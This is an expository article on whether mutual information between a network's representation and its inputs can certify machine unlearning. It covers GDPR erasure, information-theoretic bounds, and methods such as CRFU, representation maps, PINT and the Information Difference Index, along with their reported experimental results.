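# Can mutual information between a learned representation and its inputs certify that a sample has been forgotten?

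## Forgetting, representations and mutual information

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and most early work responded to privacy law (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, 2026).

The main law here is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Its Article 17 gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data, for instance after they withdraw consent or if the processing was unlawful. There are exceptions, such as for freedom of expression and certain scientific research. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, described erasure as one of the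 GDPR rights that people exercise most often.

Erasing a row of data from a model is harder than erasing it from a database, because training has already used the row to adjust the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its behaviour. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board accepted that personal data may stay "absorbed" in those weights and that someone might later extract it. The French regulator CNIL applies the right to erasure to any model that is not anonymous, and in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) it names retraining as the most effective response. Because retraining is so expensive, however, CNIL says a developer can in principle refuse a public figure who asks to be removed from a large language model. The developer must in principle offer a remedy to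 an insurance customer whose claim settlement appears in a model's answers. Where retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL falls back on output filters, which leave the data in the model.

Unlearning methods aim to be better than a filter and cheaper than retraining. Researchers call the records to be removed the forget set and the rest the retain set. Since Cao and Yang, the ideal has been a model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues give a toy case in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026), where the "model" is the sum of n numbers. Subtracting one number gives exactly the same result as adding up the others. This doesn't work for a neural network, because training proceeds in small updates that each depend on all the earlier ones, so a single record affects everything that comes after it. Shrishak lists this among the main obstacles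 in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (2025), a report for the EDPB. Shrishak also notes that retraining works well for small models but is very expensive for large ones (and it assumes that the developer still has the data).

Two runs of the same training give slightly different weights, because the starting point and the order of the examples are random. A precise standard therefore has to compare distributions of models. In the definition that Triantafillou and colleagues treat as the classic one, an unlearning method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible weights,

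Pr[retrained ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero the two distributions are identical, which is exact unlearning. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one than under the other.

A model can meet this standard and still classify forgotten samples correctly. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a forget set of two circles and a star, where the retain set has many other circles but few other stars. The retrained model still classifies the forgotten circles correctly and gets the star wrong, and a successful unlearning method should do the same. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, similarly observe that anyone can guess that a forgotten face had two eyes. The information that matters is the additional information the model reveals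 because it trained on the record. Triantafillou and colleagues prefer to call this "untraining", and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour of which the forget set is only a sample. Deletion requests call for untraining. Changing a model's outputs is not enough either; *Position* (2026) makes this point about language models, where "unlearning" often refers to such interventions.

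Most researchers still measure forgetting against a retrained model, but Cohen and colleagues show that retraining can expose people who never asked for a deletion. Suppose a service publishes the median of an odd number of values, and the lower of the two middle values when the count is even. Alice, whose value lies above the median, withdraws. The new median is the next value down, so somebody else's value is now public. For some tasks, an attacker who controls a handful of records can delete them one by one and reconstruct almost the whole dataset from the successive retrained outputs.

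### Encoder and representation

*An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) divides an image-classifying neural network into an encoder and a head. The head is the last one to three layers, which turn features into class scores, and the encoder is everything before it. For each input, the encoder computes a vector of internal activations, called the representation, Z. Researchers can choose where to divide the network. *Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026), for example, takes Z from the penultimate layer.

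Outputs can mislead, which is one reason to examine Z. Jeon and colleagues took an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), froze its encoder, and retrained only the single-layer head, for 6.2 seconds, so that it would no longer predict one of the classes. Compared with five published unlearning methods, this method ranked first on membership inference, a test in which an attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training data. It ranked second on how closely its outputs resembled those of a model retrained without the forgotten class. Because the encoder was unchanged, every internal feature of the supposedly forgotten images was still there.

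### Measuring information

To say how much is "still there" takes a few definitions. Take four inputs, a, b, c and d, each with probability 1/4. The entropy of X, the input, is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x),

and it measures uncertainty about X. Here it is ln 4, about 1.386. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

Now let an encoder map a and b to the code 0, and c and d to the code 1. Someone who sees the code still has two equally likely candidates, so the remaining uncertainty, the conditional entropy H(X|Z), is ln 2. Mutual information is the reduction:

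I(Z;X) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = ln 4 − ln 2 = ln 2.

Mutual information is symmetric, so H(Z) − H(Z|X) gives the same number. Here the code has entropy ln 2 and the input determines the code, so the difference is ln 2. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a discrete variable carries H(X) nats of information about itself, whereas a continuous one carries infinitely many. If an encoder copied a continuous input, its output would therefore have infinite mutual information with that input.

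Mutual information is a special case of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln (P(x)/Q(x)).

The KL divergence is zero only when P and Q are the same, and swapping them generally changes the value. I(Z;X) is the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution of input and code and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. In the example, four pairs, (a,0), (b,0), (c,1) and (d,1), each have probability 1/4. If input and code were independent, each of the eight possible pairs would have probability 1/8. The ratio is 2 wherever the actual probability is nonzero, so the average logarithm is ln 2 again. Golatkar and colleagues use an equivalent form, in which I(Z;X) is the average, over inputs x, of the KL divergence between the distribution of Z given x and the overall distribution of Z.

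Total variation (TV) is a more tangible way to compare P and Q. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, and it equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)|. For the two joint distributions just described, it is 1/2. If a fair coin decides whether an attacker sees a sample from P or from Q, the attacker's best possible guess is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 75% here. With ε = 0, (ε, δ)-unlearning means that the total variation between unlearned and retrained models is at most δ.

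### Data processing, Fano and Pinsker

Suppose that G is something computed from Z without another look at X. It might be a class prediction or an attacker's guess, and the computation may involve fresh randomness. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that

I(X;G) ≤ I(X;Z).

G must be independent of X given Z, which information theorists write as the Markov chain X → Z → G.

The proof needs only the chain rule, which splits what a pair of variables reveals about X into what the first reveals and what the second adds:

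I(X; Z,G) = I(X;Z) + I(X;G|Z).

The last term is conditional mutual information, the average information that G carries about X when Z is already in hand. (To get the rule, write H(X) − H(X|Z,G) as the sum of H(X) − H(X|Z) and H(X|Z) − H(X|Z,G).) Taking the pair in the other order gives

I(X; Z,G) = I(X;G) + I(X;Z|G).

The two right-hand sides are equal. In the first, I(X;G|Z) is zero because G depends on X only through Z. Hence I(X;Z) = I(X;G) + I(X;Z|G), and since conditional mutual information is never negative, I(X;G) cannot exceed I(X;Z). A bound on I(X;Z) looks attractive because it covers every prediction and every attack that works from Z alone, including attacks not yet devised.

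Nats are hard to interpret without some link to what an attacker can do, and Fano's inequality supplies one. Suppose X has M possible values and someone guesses it from Z, with probability p of being wrong. Then

H_b(p) + p ln(M − 1) ≥ H(X|Z),

where H_b(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability p. *Quantum information theory* has a short proof, again from the chain rule. The idea is to ask first whether the guess was wrong, a question with at most H_b(p) of uncertainty. Only if it was wrong is there anything left to find out, and then M − 1 candidates remain. When all M values are equally likely, the inequality implies the simpler form that Scarlett and Cevher (2019) use in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*:

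p ≥ 1 − (I(Z;X) + ln 2)/ln M.

With 1,000 equally likely records and a representation Z that contains 1 nat of information about the record, the right-hand side is 1 − 1.693/6.908, or about 0.75, so any attacker who tries to identify the record from Z is wrong at least three times in four. The simple form is useless for yes/no questions, where M = 2 and the right-hand side is never above zero, but the general form still works. If Z contains 0.01 nats of information about a fair coin flip, the best guesser is wrong at least about 43% of the time.

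Pinsker's inequality does a similar job for distinguishing two distributions:

TV(P,Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2).

Suppose the KL divergence between the weight distributions of an unlearned model and the retrained model is 0.02 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, their total variation is at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, so an attacker guessing which of the two equally likely procedures produced a given model is right at most 55% of the time. *Pinsker's inequality for adapted total variation* (Beiglböck and Zona, 2025) uses a total variation twice as large, so it writes the bound as √(2·KL).

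Pinsker's bound weakens quickly as the divergence grows, and at 2 nats it reaches 1, the largest value total variation can take. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), always stays below 1, and according to *On f-Divergences* (2018) it is the tighter of the two once the divergence passes 1.594 nats.

### What is random and what is fixed

These theorems all hold for any random variables, so they don't specify which ones to use. Published unlearning methods use three different quantities, which are easiest to distinguish by what varies and what is held fixed.

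Input information, I(Z;X), is defined for a trained model with fixed weights, so the only randomness comes from the input and any noise the encoder adds. It measures how much the representation reveals about which input produced it. In unlearning, X usually ranges over the forget set only. Almudévar and Ortega require this version of I(Z;X) to be zero after unlearning, and *CRFU* (2025), another representation method, has the same ideal.

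Source information, I(Z;B), also holds the model fixed, but the inputs come from both the forget set and the retain set. B is a yes/no label for whether an input comes from the forget set. Jeon and colleagues measure a quantity of this kind, between intermediate features and the labels of the forgotten data. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) does too, but its label separates the retain set from a mixture of both sets.

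The four-input encoder shows how far apart these two can be. Let the forget set be a and b. Both have code 0, so among forgotten inputs the code reveals nothing about which one it was, and input information is zero. Yet code 0 occurs for forgotten inputs and no others, so source information is ln 2, the most that a yes/no label allows. Now let the forget set be a and c instead. The code tells the two apart, which makes input information ln 2, while each code is equally likely to come from a forgotten or a retained input, which makes source information zero. (If X ranges over all four inputs, the data-processing inequality does put the two in order. The encoder sees the input and not its label, so B → X → Z is a Markov chain and I(Z;B) ≤ I(Z;X).)

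Weight information instead treats the weights W as random, because the training data are a random draw and training itself involves chance. It is defined as I(W;R), where R is the training record at issue, and involves no input to the model. It measures how much someone who holds the weights could learn about that record.

In the earlier sum example, the training data are two records, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and "training" adds them to give W. W is then 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 and an entropy of about 1.040 nats. Given the first record, W has two equally likely values and an entropy of ln 2. The weight information about the first record is the difference, 0.347 nats. That figure assumes the second record is unknown. If an observer already knows it, W determines the first record, and the conditional information is ln 2. After deletion by subtraction, W equals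 the second record and carries no information about the first. An observer who kept the old total can still subtract the new one and recover the deleted value exactly, which Cohen and colleagues call a differencing attack.

Golatkar and colleagues point out that mutual information is defined for random variables, whereas a developer who receives a deletion request has one trained model with one set of weights. Weight information therefore describes a training procedure across all the datasets and random seeds it might have had. If W is held constant, as it is in the other two quantities, I(W;R) is zero whatever the model has memorised.

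## The view that forgetting means a representation independent of the forgotten inputs

Almudévar and Ortega take forgetting to mean that I(Z;X) = 0 on the forget set. Mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, so p(z|x), the distribution of the representation given the input, must be the same for every forgotten x.

The argument for this condition rests on the data-processing inequality. If Z is independent of the forgotten inputs, so is every prediction, reconstruction or attack computed from Z alone. An attacker trying to pick out one of 1,000 equally likely forgotten records from Z would be right one time in a thousand, regardless of computing power. A small amount of remaining mutual information does little harm. If Z holds 0.1 nats about the record, the general form of Fano's inequality limits any attacker's success rate to below 4%.

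The condition also detects failures that output tests miss. For example, the classifier in which Jeon and colleagues retrained only the last layer would fail a test of I(Z;X). The test also needs no retrained model for comparison. Almudévar and Ortega argue that a representation should be easier to correct than a network's weights because it typically has orders of magnitude fewer dimensions than the network has weights.

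### The information bottleneck

A representation that is the same constant for every input satisfies the condition perfectly and is useless. Unlearning methods therefore need a second objective that preserves what the model should still know, and they take the general idea from the information bottleneck. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, set out to define the relevant part of a signal. One of their examples is speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, yet it keeps the words. What counts as relevant depends on a second variable Y (here, the words), and the best code Z keeps a given amount of information about Y with as little as possible about X. Finding it means minimising

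I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y).

With β = 0 the best code is a single point, and as β grows the code keeps more and more detail.

*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) made the information bottleneck trainable for neural networks, with the class label as Y. For each image, the encoder computes the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution and draws Z from it. Training maximises I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X). Because β now multiplies I(Z;X) instead of I(Z;Y), a large β means strong compression. The methods below follow this convention. Alemi and colleagues describe the second term as encouraging Z to "forget" X.

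On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the compressed network misclassified 1.13% of test images, against 1.38% for an ordinary network. The error was lowest when Z kept between 10 and 100 bits about the image. Once β rose above about 0.01, errors rose sharply, because Z then held less than log₂ 10 bits (about 2.3 nats), too little to distinguish ten digits. At intermediate values of β, Alemi and colleagues noticed an effect closer to privacy, in which the codes of different images of the same digit overlapped so much that an outsider would struggle to infer which image the model was representing.

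Their network "forgets" every input to the same degree. To turn the bottleneck into an unlearning method, a developer applies the compression term to the forget set and adds a constraint that protects the rest. (Not every method with "bottleneck" in its name works on activations. Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Information Bottleneck*, treat the vector of trained weights as the representation.)

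### An upper limit that a computer can minimise

Training can't minimise I(Z;X) directly. Written as

I(Z;X) = H(Z) − H(Z|X),

it has one easy term and one hard one. H(Z|X) is the entropy of the noise that the encoder adds, and the designer chose that noise. H(Z) requires the overall distribution p(z), which is a blend of the distributions p(z|x) for all possible inputs.

The way round this is to choose some convenient distribution r(z) and use it in place of p(z). KL divergence is never negative, so

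0 ≤ KL(p(z)‖r(z)) = Σ p(z) ln p(z) − Σ p(z) ln r(z).

Rearranging gives an upper limit on the hard term:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) ln p(z) ≤ −Σ p(z) ln r(z).

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy from p to r. Putting it in place of H(Z) gives

I(Z;X) ≤ −Σ p(z) ln r(z) − H(Z|X).

Since p(z) is the average of p(z|x) over inputs, both terms on the right are averages over x, and they combine into a single divergence:

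I(Z;X) ≤ E KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)),

where E is the average over inputs. (For continuous Z, integrals replace the sums.) The derivation discarded only one quantity, so the gap between the two sides is exactly KL(p(z)‖r(z)).

The four-input encoder, which maps a and b to code 0 and c and d to code 1, has a mutual information of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If r gives each code probability 1/2, every input has a divergence of ln 2, so the limit equals the mutual information. If r gives code 0 probability 3/4 and code 1 probability 1/4, the divergences are ln(4/3) for a and b and ln 4 for c and d. Their average is 0.837 nats, which exceeds the mutual information by KL(p‖r), or 0.144 nats.

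Tishby and colleagues state the general result as a lemma. The average divergence is smallest when r is p(z) itself, and that minimum is the mutual information, so a poor choice of r can only make the limit too high. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) traces the bound to Barber and Agakov and notes that it is available only when p(z|x) is known, as it is when the designer builds the noise into the encoder.

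The usual choice for r is a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. If the encoder's output for x is also Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ in a given dimension, that dimension contributes

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

With μ = 1 and σ = 1, this is 0.5 nats. Reducing σ to 0.1 raises it to 2.31 nats, and it grows without bound as σ approaches zero. The upper limit is therefore infinite, and so useless, for an encoder with no noise. When the upper limit is zero, every input produces the same pure noise, and Z is independent of X.

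### Compressing a classifier further

*CRFU* (compressive representation forgetting unlearning) starts from a classifier trained with the bottleneck and compresses it further on the forget set. Ideally, I(Z;X) and I(Z;Y) would both be zero for forgotten inputs and their labels. The input loss is the limit just derived, averaged over forgotten images, with a standard Gaussian as r. It pushes each forgotten image's code towards pure noise.

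The label loss is the average log-probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of a forgotten image, so minimising it makes the correct label unlikely. This is a weaker tool because Alemi and colleagues use the same expression, plus the constant H(Y), as a lower bound on I(Z;Y), and reducing a lower bound does not necessarily reduce I(Z;Y) itself. A classifier that labelled every forgotten 3 as an 8 and every forgotten 8 as a 3 would make this loss very low, but Z would still reveal the label.

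On their own, these two losses would ruin the model, so *CRFU* adds a remembering constraint to each. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, runs the forgotten images through both versions, and penalises the KL divergence between them, once for the codes and once for the predictions. This requires no retained data, but the forgetting and remembering terms have opposite effects on the same codes, and any compromise between them leaves some information in Z. The unlearning rate (0.1 in the main experiments) sets the weight of forgetting.

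There is also a proof that minimising the combined loss is equivalent to retraining on the retain set. It assumes that the information about forgotten inputs and the information about retained inputs add up to the information about all inputs, which isn't true in general.

In the four-input encoder, with a and b as the forget set, input information is zero within the forget set and within the remaining pair, but ln 2 over all four inputs. The proof also shows only that the combined loss is an upper bound on the retraining loss, so minimising it does not necessarily minimise the retraining loss. How close the method comes to retraining therefore has to be tested by experiment.

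*CRFU* assumes an attacker who can query the model before and after unlearning but can't look inside it. The attacker also knows both training algorithms, holds data from the same distribution, and trains an attack model on the differences between the two sets of answers. Because the answers derive from Z, the experiments attack Z directly, as the worst case. *CRFU* acknowledges that an attacker may still infer the labels of forgotten records, since a useful Z must keep label information.

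The privacy test on MNIST used a forget set of nine images and varied β from 0 (no compression) to 1. One attack tried to reconstruct the images. Its mean squared error rose from 231.31 to 668.07, and the reconstructions became blurry. The other attack was membership inference, scored by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. The AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.515, where 0.5 is guessing. The compression also lowered accuracy from 97.45% to 95.75%. On CIFAR-10, the membership attack's AUC fell from 0.821 to 0.571, so the attack remained more effective than on MNIST.

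These figures show that compression makes attacks less effective, but they are weaker evidence of forgetting. The experiment varied β in both the original training and the unlearning, so it compares heavily compressed models with uncompressed ones, and some or all of the protection may have existed before any deletion request. The reported divergence from the standard Gaussian, which fell from 12.39 to 0.14 on MNIST, is also hard to interpret. By Fano's inequality, if a classifier can identify ten equally common digits from a code with 95.75% accuracy, the code contains at least 2.0 nats of information about the label, so 0.14 can't be the full divergence for ordinary test images.

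A separate experiment tested erasure with a backdoor, a pattern planted in some training images that teaches the model to give a chosen wrong answer whenever the pattern appears. The images with the pattern made up 6% of the training data and served as the forget set. If unlearning works, the pattern should lose its effect. On MNIST, the pattern triggered the wrong answer on 100% of these images before unlearning, 0.58% afterwards, and 0.08% in a retrained model. Unlearning took 0.15 seconds, compared with 41.36 seconds for retraining. Test accuracy fell from 97.6% to 94.72%, compared with 87.99% and 92.97% after two earlier unlearning methods. All three methods stopped as soon as the backdoor's success rate fell below 2%, because further unlearning would have damaged the model more.

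This is good evidence that the model lost an association it had learned from the forget set. But the result came at β = 0.001, where the reconstruction error in the privacy test was only 252.23 and the membership AUC was 0.653, both close to the values without compression. The strong erasure results therefore came from different models than the strong privacy results.

*SCU* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) applies the same condition to systems without class labels, in which an encoder compresses data (such as readings from body sensors) for transmission and a decoder reconstructs them. It again aims for zero mutual information between Z and the erased data, for both the encoder and the decoder. Removing this information damages the reconstruction of everyone else's data, so *SCU* then adds a repair stage that retrains on the retain set and uses the erased data as negative examples.

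### Adding a map to an unchanged encoder

Almudévar and Ortega leave the trained network as it is and insert a small map f after its penultimate layer. The map turns each representation Z into a new vector Z′, and only Z′ goes to the final layer. In the main version, f is linear, on the theory that information in late layers is almost linearly separable.

Two losses train the map. The first protects the retain set, and its formal basis is the condition I(Z′;Z|X) = 0 for retained X. Taken literally, this condition does nothing. Their encoder is deterministic, so X already fixes Z, and the condition holds for every f, including one that sends all inputs to the same point. The protection comes from the choice of r in the variational bound, a Gaussian centred on the original representation. They model the output of f as Gaussian too, with variance 1 in every dimension, and for two such Gaussians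 with means a and b,

KL = ½‖a − b‖².

The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at a point z is ½(‖z − b‖² − ‖z − a‖²). For z drawn from the first Gaussian in d dimensions, the average of ‖z − a‖² is d and the average of ‖z − b‖² is d + ‖a − b‖², so the average log ratio is ½‖a − b‖². The retention loss is therefore half the average squared distance between z and f(z), which penalises any movement of retained representations.

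The forgetting loss is derived from the upper bound on I(Z′;X) over the forget set, where r is a mixture of Gaussians centred on the original representations of all the training data, both retained and forgotten. Because KL divergence is convex, the divergence from a mixture is at most the average of the divergences from its components. This gives a loss equal to half the average squared distance between f(z), for a forgotten z, and the original representation of a random training input. The mean minimizes the average squared distance to a set of points, so the loss pulls every forgotten record towards the mean representation of the whole dataset. If every forgotten record reached that mean, Z′ would be constant on the forget set and I(Z′;X) would be zero, although the loss would still be positive. The Gaussian noise exists only in the model of f, so the bound does not apply to a system that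 passes f(z) on without noise.

The map minimises the sum of the two losses, with a weight β of 0.001 on forgetting.

A second version works without the retain set, which a developer may no longer have or be allowed to use. It relies on neural collapse, the tendency of well-trained classifiers to cluster each class's representations around a point aligned with that class's weight vector in the final layer. The weight vectors can therefore replace the missing data. The retention loss keeps each weight vector in place, and the forgetting loss pulls forgotten records towards the average of the weight vectors, weighted by class size. The developer needs the forgotten records, the final layer's weights and the number of training examples in each class.

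The first experiment removed one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, five of the hundred in CIFAR-100, and ten from Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy on the forgotten classes fell to 1.9%, 0.2% and 0.6%. On the remaining classes it was 93.5%, 73.4% and 58.7%, within about a point of the retrained model on each dataset. The version without retained data reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes to similar levels (4.0%, 0.2% and 0.5%), but its accuracy on the remaining classes dropped to 51.6% on Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, this version ran 757 times faster than retraining, and the main version ran 233 times faster.

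The second experiment removed a random 10% of the training images, which is closer to what deletion requests look like. The model must still recognise the classes these images belong to, so its accuracy on them is a poor measure of forgetting. Almudévar and Ortega therefore used a membership inference attack. Their target was the attack's score on the retrained model rather than 50%, because the forgotten images come from the same collection as the retained ones.

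| Membership-attack accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.0 | 70.5 | 79.2 |
| Retrained model | 54.2 | 68.7 | 73.0 |
| With the added map | 57.7 | 70.9 | 75.6 |
| With the added map, no retained data | 55.2 | 70.3 | 74.3 |

The table supports a less favourable reading of the main version's scores than Almudévar and Ortega give. They call the scores slightly conservative and say that they tightly mirror retraining. On CIFAR-10, however, the map closed 0.3 points of the 3.8-point gap between the original and retrained models, and five of the six rival methods came closer to the target. On CIFAR-100 the score moved slightly the wrong way, by less than the variation between runs. Only on Tiny ImageNet did the map close more than half of the gap, and it beat all six rivals there. Almudévar and Ortega also stress that the method kept accuracy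 on retained images at or near 100%, and that its predictions were closer to the retrained model's than any rival's.

The contrast with class forgetting has a plausible explanation in the geometry. A forgotten class forms its own cluster, which a map can move without disturbing the others. Randomly chosen images lie among retained images of the same class, and a simple map that moves one group moves the other. The results for larger β fit this account. On CIFAR-10, raising β to 0.1 brought the attack down to 50%, but accuracy on retained training images collapsed to between 12% and 14%, little better than guessing among ten classes. The condition I(Z′;X) = 0 was within reach only for a model that had stopped working. (A retrained model would itself recognise most of these images, so zero may be the wrong target for them.)

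Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge that the method protects only against people who query the model from outside. The encoder is unchanged, so anyone with the weights can still obtain the original Z, which encodes the forget set. They suggest training the whole encoder with the same losses, which would remove this weakness but require much more computation. The map also delays every prediction, but only by about a microsecond. The version without retained data depends on the degree of neural collapse. When they added noise to the stand-in weight vectors, forgetting on CIFAR-10 remained effective, but accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 93.2% to as low as 71.5%.

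### Independence from the next word

Language models allow a weaker requirement than independence from the forgotten inputs. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) point out in *Forget What Comes Next* that a model can recite a memorised text only if its representation of the words so far carries information about the next word. Their method, PINT, makes the representation Z independent of the next token T (a word or part of a word) on the forget set, though Z may still reveal the preceding words.

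They measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) instead of mutual information. HSIC compares two tables covering every pair of positions in a text. One records how similar the representations at the two positions are, and the other records whether the same token follows both. HSIC is high if positions with the same next token tend to have similar representations. With suitable similarity measures, it is zero exactly when Z and T are independent, and it can be estimated from a batch of examples without a stand-in distribution r. But HSIC isn't measured in nats, so Fano's inequality can't convert it into an attacker's error rate.

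Shkabrii and colleagues prove a substitute. Let EM be the fraction of forgotten tokens that the model predicts correctly, and EM₀ the fraction it would get right if the true tokens were shuffled at random, which credits it for common words such as "was". Then

EM − EM₀ ≤ C √HSIC(Z,T).

If Z and T are independent, the prediction is also independent of T, and the model does no better than EM₀. The factor C depends on the model and is small when nearby representations lead to the same prediction. It could grow as HSIC falls and cancel the benefit, but it never did in the paper's experiments, which used models with up to 7 billion parameters.

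The weaker condition has a practical advantage, which the paper illustrates with a fictitious author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. An older method, RMU, pushes all forgotten representations towards one random vector. If all the representations reach that vector, the model has to give both parents the same occupation, or none. Under PINT, the representations can stay different as long as the differences don't reveal the true answer, so the model may reply that the parents were an actor and a literature professor. Across eight tests, which included personal information and copyrighted books, PINT had the best average trade-off between forgetting and usefulness. A test based on random noise planted in the training data checks whether the noise still correlates with the model's gradients after unlearning. Only PINT passed this test while keeping the model nearly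 as useful as before.

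## The view that forgotten data should be indistinguishable from other data

A network can encode an image in detail without having trained on it. A good encoder produces different vectors for two photographs taken this morning, and a model retrained without the forgotten images does the same for any two of them. The mutual information between its representations and its inputs therefore stays high, even for the forgotten images. Reducing it to zero damages the model, which is what happened when Almudévar and Ortega put more weight on forgetting randomly chosen images.

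Limiting source information, I(Z;B), is a weaker requirement. Z may describe a forgotten input in full, as long as nobody can tell from Z that the input belongs to the forget set. Xu and Strohmer write that methods in the bottleneck tradition compress away everything about a record, while their own method removes only the information that the forget set adds to the retain set.

Zero mutual information isn't always the right target here either. Suppose the forget set is every cat photograph in CIFAR-10. A network trained only on the other nine classes will still produce different features for cats than for ships, so Z carries information about B. Jeon and colleagues handle this by comparing each model with a retrained one. Xu and Strohmer try to do without the retrained model.

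### The Information Difference Index

Jeon and colleagues measure source information at several depths of the network. Write Z_ℓ for the activations at layer ℓ. To estimate I(Z_ℓ;B), they freeze the network up to that layer, reset the later layers to random values, and train them to turn each z into a new vector f(z). They also train two vectors, g(0) and g(1), one for each value of B. The product f(z)·g(b) is a score, s(z,b), which should be high when z and b belong together. For a batch of K inputs, training maximises an objective known as InfoNCE:

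(1/K) Σₖ ln [ exp s(zₖ,bₖ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ exp s(zₖ,bⱼ) ) ].

The denominator averages the scores of all the labels in the batch. Suppose half the batch comes from the forget set. If the features contain no information about the source, both labels get the same score, every fraction is 1, and the objective is zero. If the features identify the source perfectly, the right label scores much higher than the wrong one, the denominator is about half the numerator, and the objective reaches ln 2. In general, the objective is a lower bound on I(Z_ℓ;B), so the true value may be higher than the estimate.

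The Information Difference Index (IDI) adds up these estimates over layers and rescales them. With subscripts u, r and o for the unlearned, retrained and original models,

IDI = Σ_ℓ [I_u(Z_ℓ;B) − I_r(Z_ℓ;B)] / Σ_ℓ [I_o(Z_ℓ;B) − I_r(Z_ℓ;B)].

The retrained model scores 0 and the original scores 1. Suppose that at two layers the original model has 0.40 and 0.38 nats, the retrained model 0.36 and 0.30, and the unlearned model 0.38 and 0.34. Summed over both layers, the unlearned model exceeds the retrained model by 0.06 nats and the original exceeds it by 0.12. The index is the ratio of these, 0.5, so unlearning has removed half of the excess. A negative score means that the features distinguish the forget set less well than a retrained model's would, which Jeon and colleagues call over-unlearning.

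Early layers hardly differ between the original and retrained models, so in practice the sum covers only the last few blocks of the network. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, the calculation takes under five minutes.

### Forgetting a whole class

The index was a response to head distillation, an experiment in which Jeon and colleagues retrained only a classifier's last layer and did well on output tests. They set the original model's score for the forgotten class to minus infinity and trained the last layer to imitate the resulting outputs. This was 30 to 60 times faster than the competing methods. The retrained model scores exactly 1 on the index because its encoder is unchanged.

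A second experiment showed that the information left in the encoder is easy to use. Jeon and colleagues replaced every model's last layer with a randomly initialised one, froze the encoder, and trained the new layer on a random 2% of the full data, including the forgotten class. Accuracy on test images of that class was at most 41% with the retrained model's encoder, but more than 82% with encoders from three published unlearning methods.

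Two of those three methods train the model on forgotten images with random wrong labels. One does this directly, while SALUN changes only the weights that respond most strongly to the forget set. Their index scores are also among the highest in the table below. Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set. SCRUB trains the model to agree with the original on retained data and to disagree with it on forgotten data.

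| CIFAR-10, one class forgotten | IDI | Forgotten images that an attack labels as training data (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0 | 10.64 | 95.64 |
| Head distillation | 1.000 | 2.05 | 95.22 |
| SALUN | 0.936 | 0.01 | 95.42 |
| Random labels | 0.830 | 0.00 | 95.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.671 | 0.17 | 95.12 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 19.73 | 95.37 |
| COLA | 0.010 | 12.64 | 95.36 |

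COLA ("collapse and align") is Jeon and colleagues' own method, and it never uses the forget set. The first phase trains the encoder to pull retained images of the same class into tight clusters. As the clusters shrink, the forgotten images lose their separate region and fall into the clusters of other classes. The second phase trains the whole network on the retain set as usual, so that the encoder and last layer are aligned again.

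COLA's near-zero score is weak evidence for the index, since the same group designed both and built COLA to remove what the index measures. The head-retraining test is better evidence, because it doesn't involve mutual information and it ranks the methods similarly. In that test, COLA's encoder also gave a low accuracy, close to the retrained model's.

Scores don't carry over well from one dataset to another. SCRUB's score rises from −0.056 on CIFAR-10 to 0.339 on CIFAR-100 and 0.517 when the task is to forget five classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Fine-tuning's score falls from 0.671 on CIFAR-10 to 0.102 on ImageNet. COLA's stays within 0.04 of zero on all three datasets.

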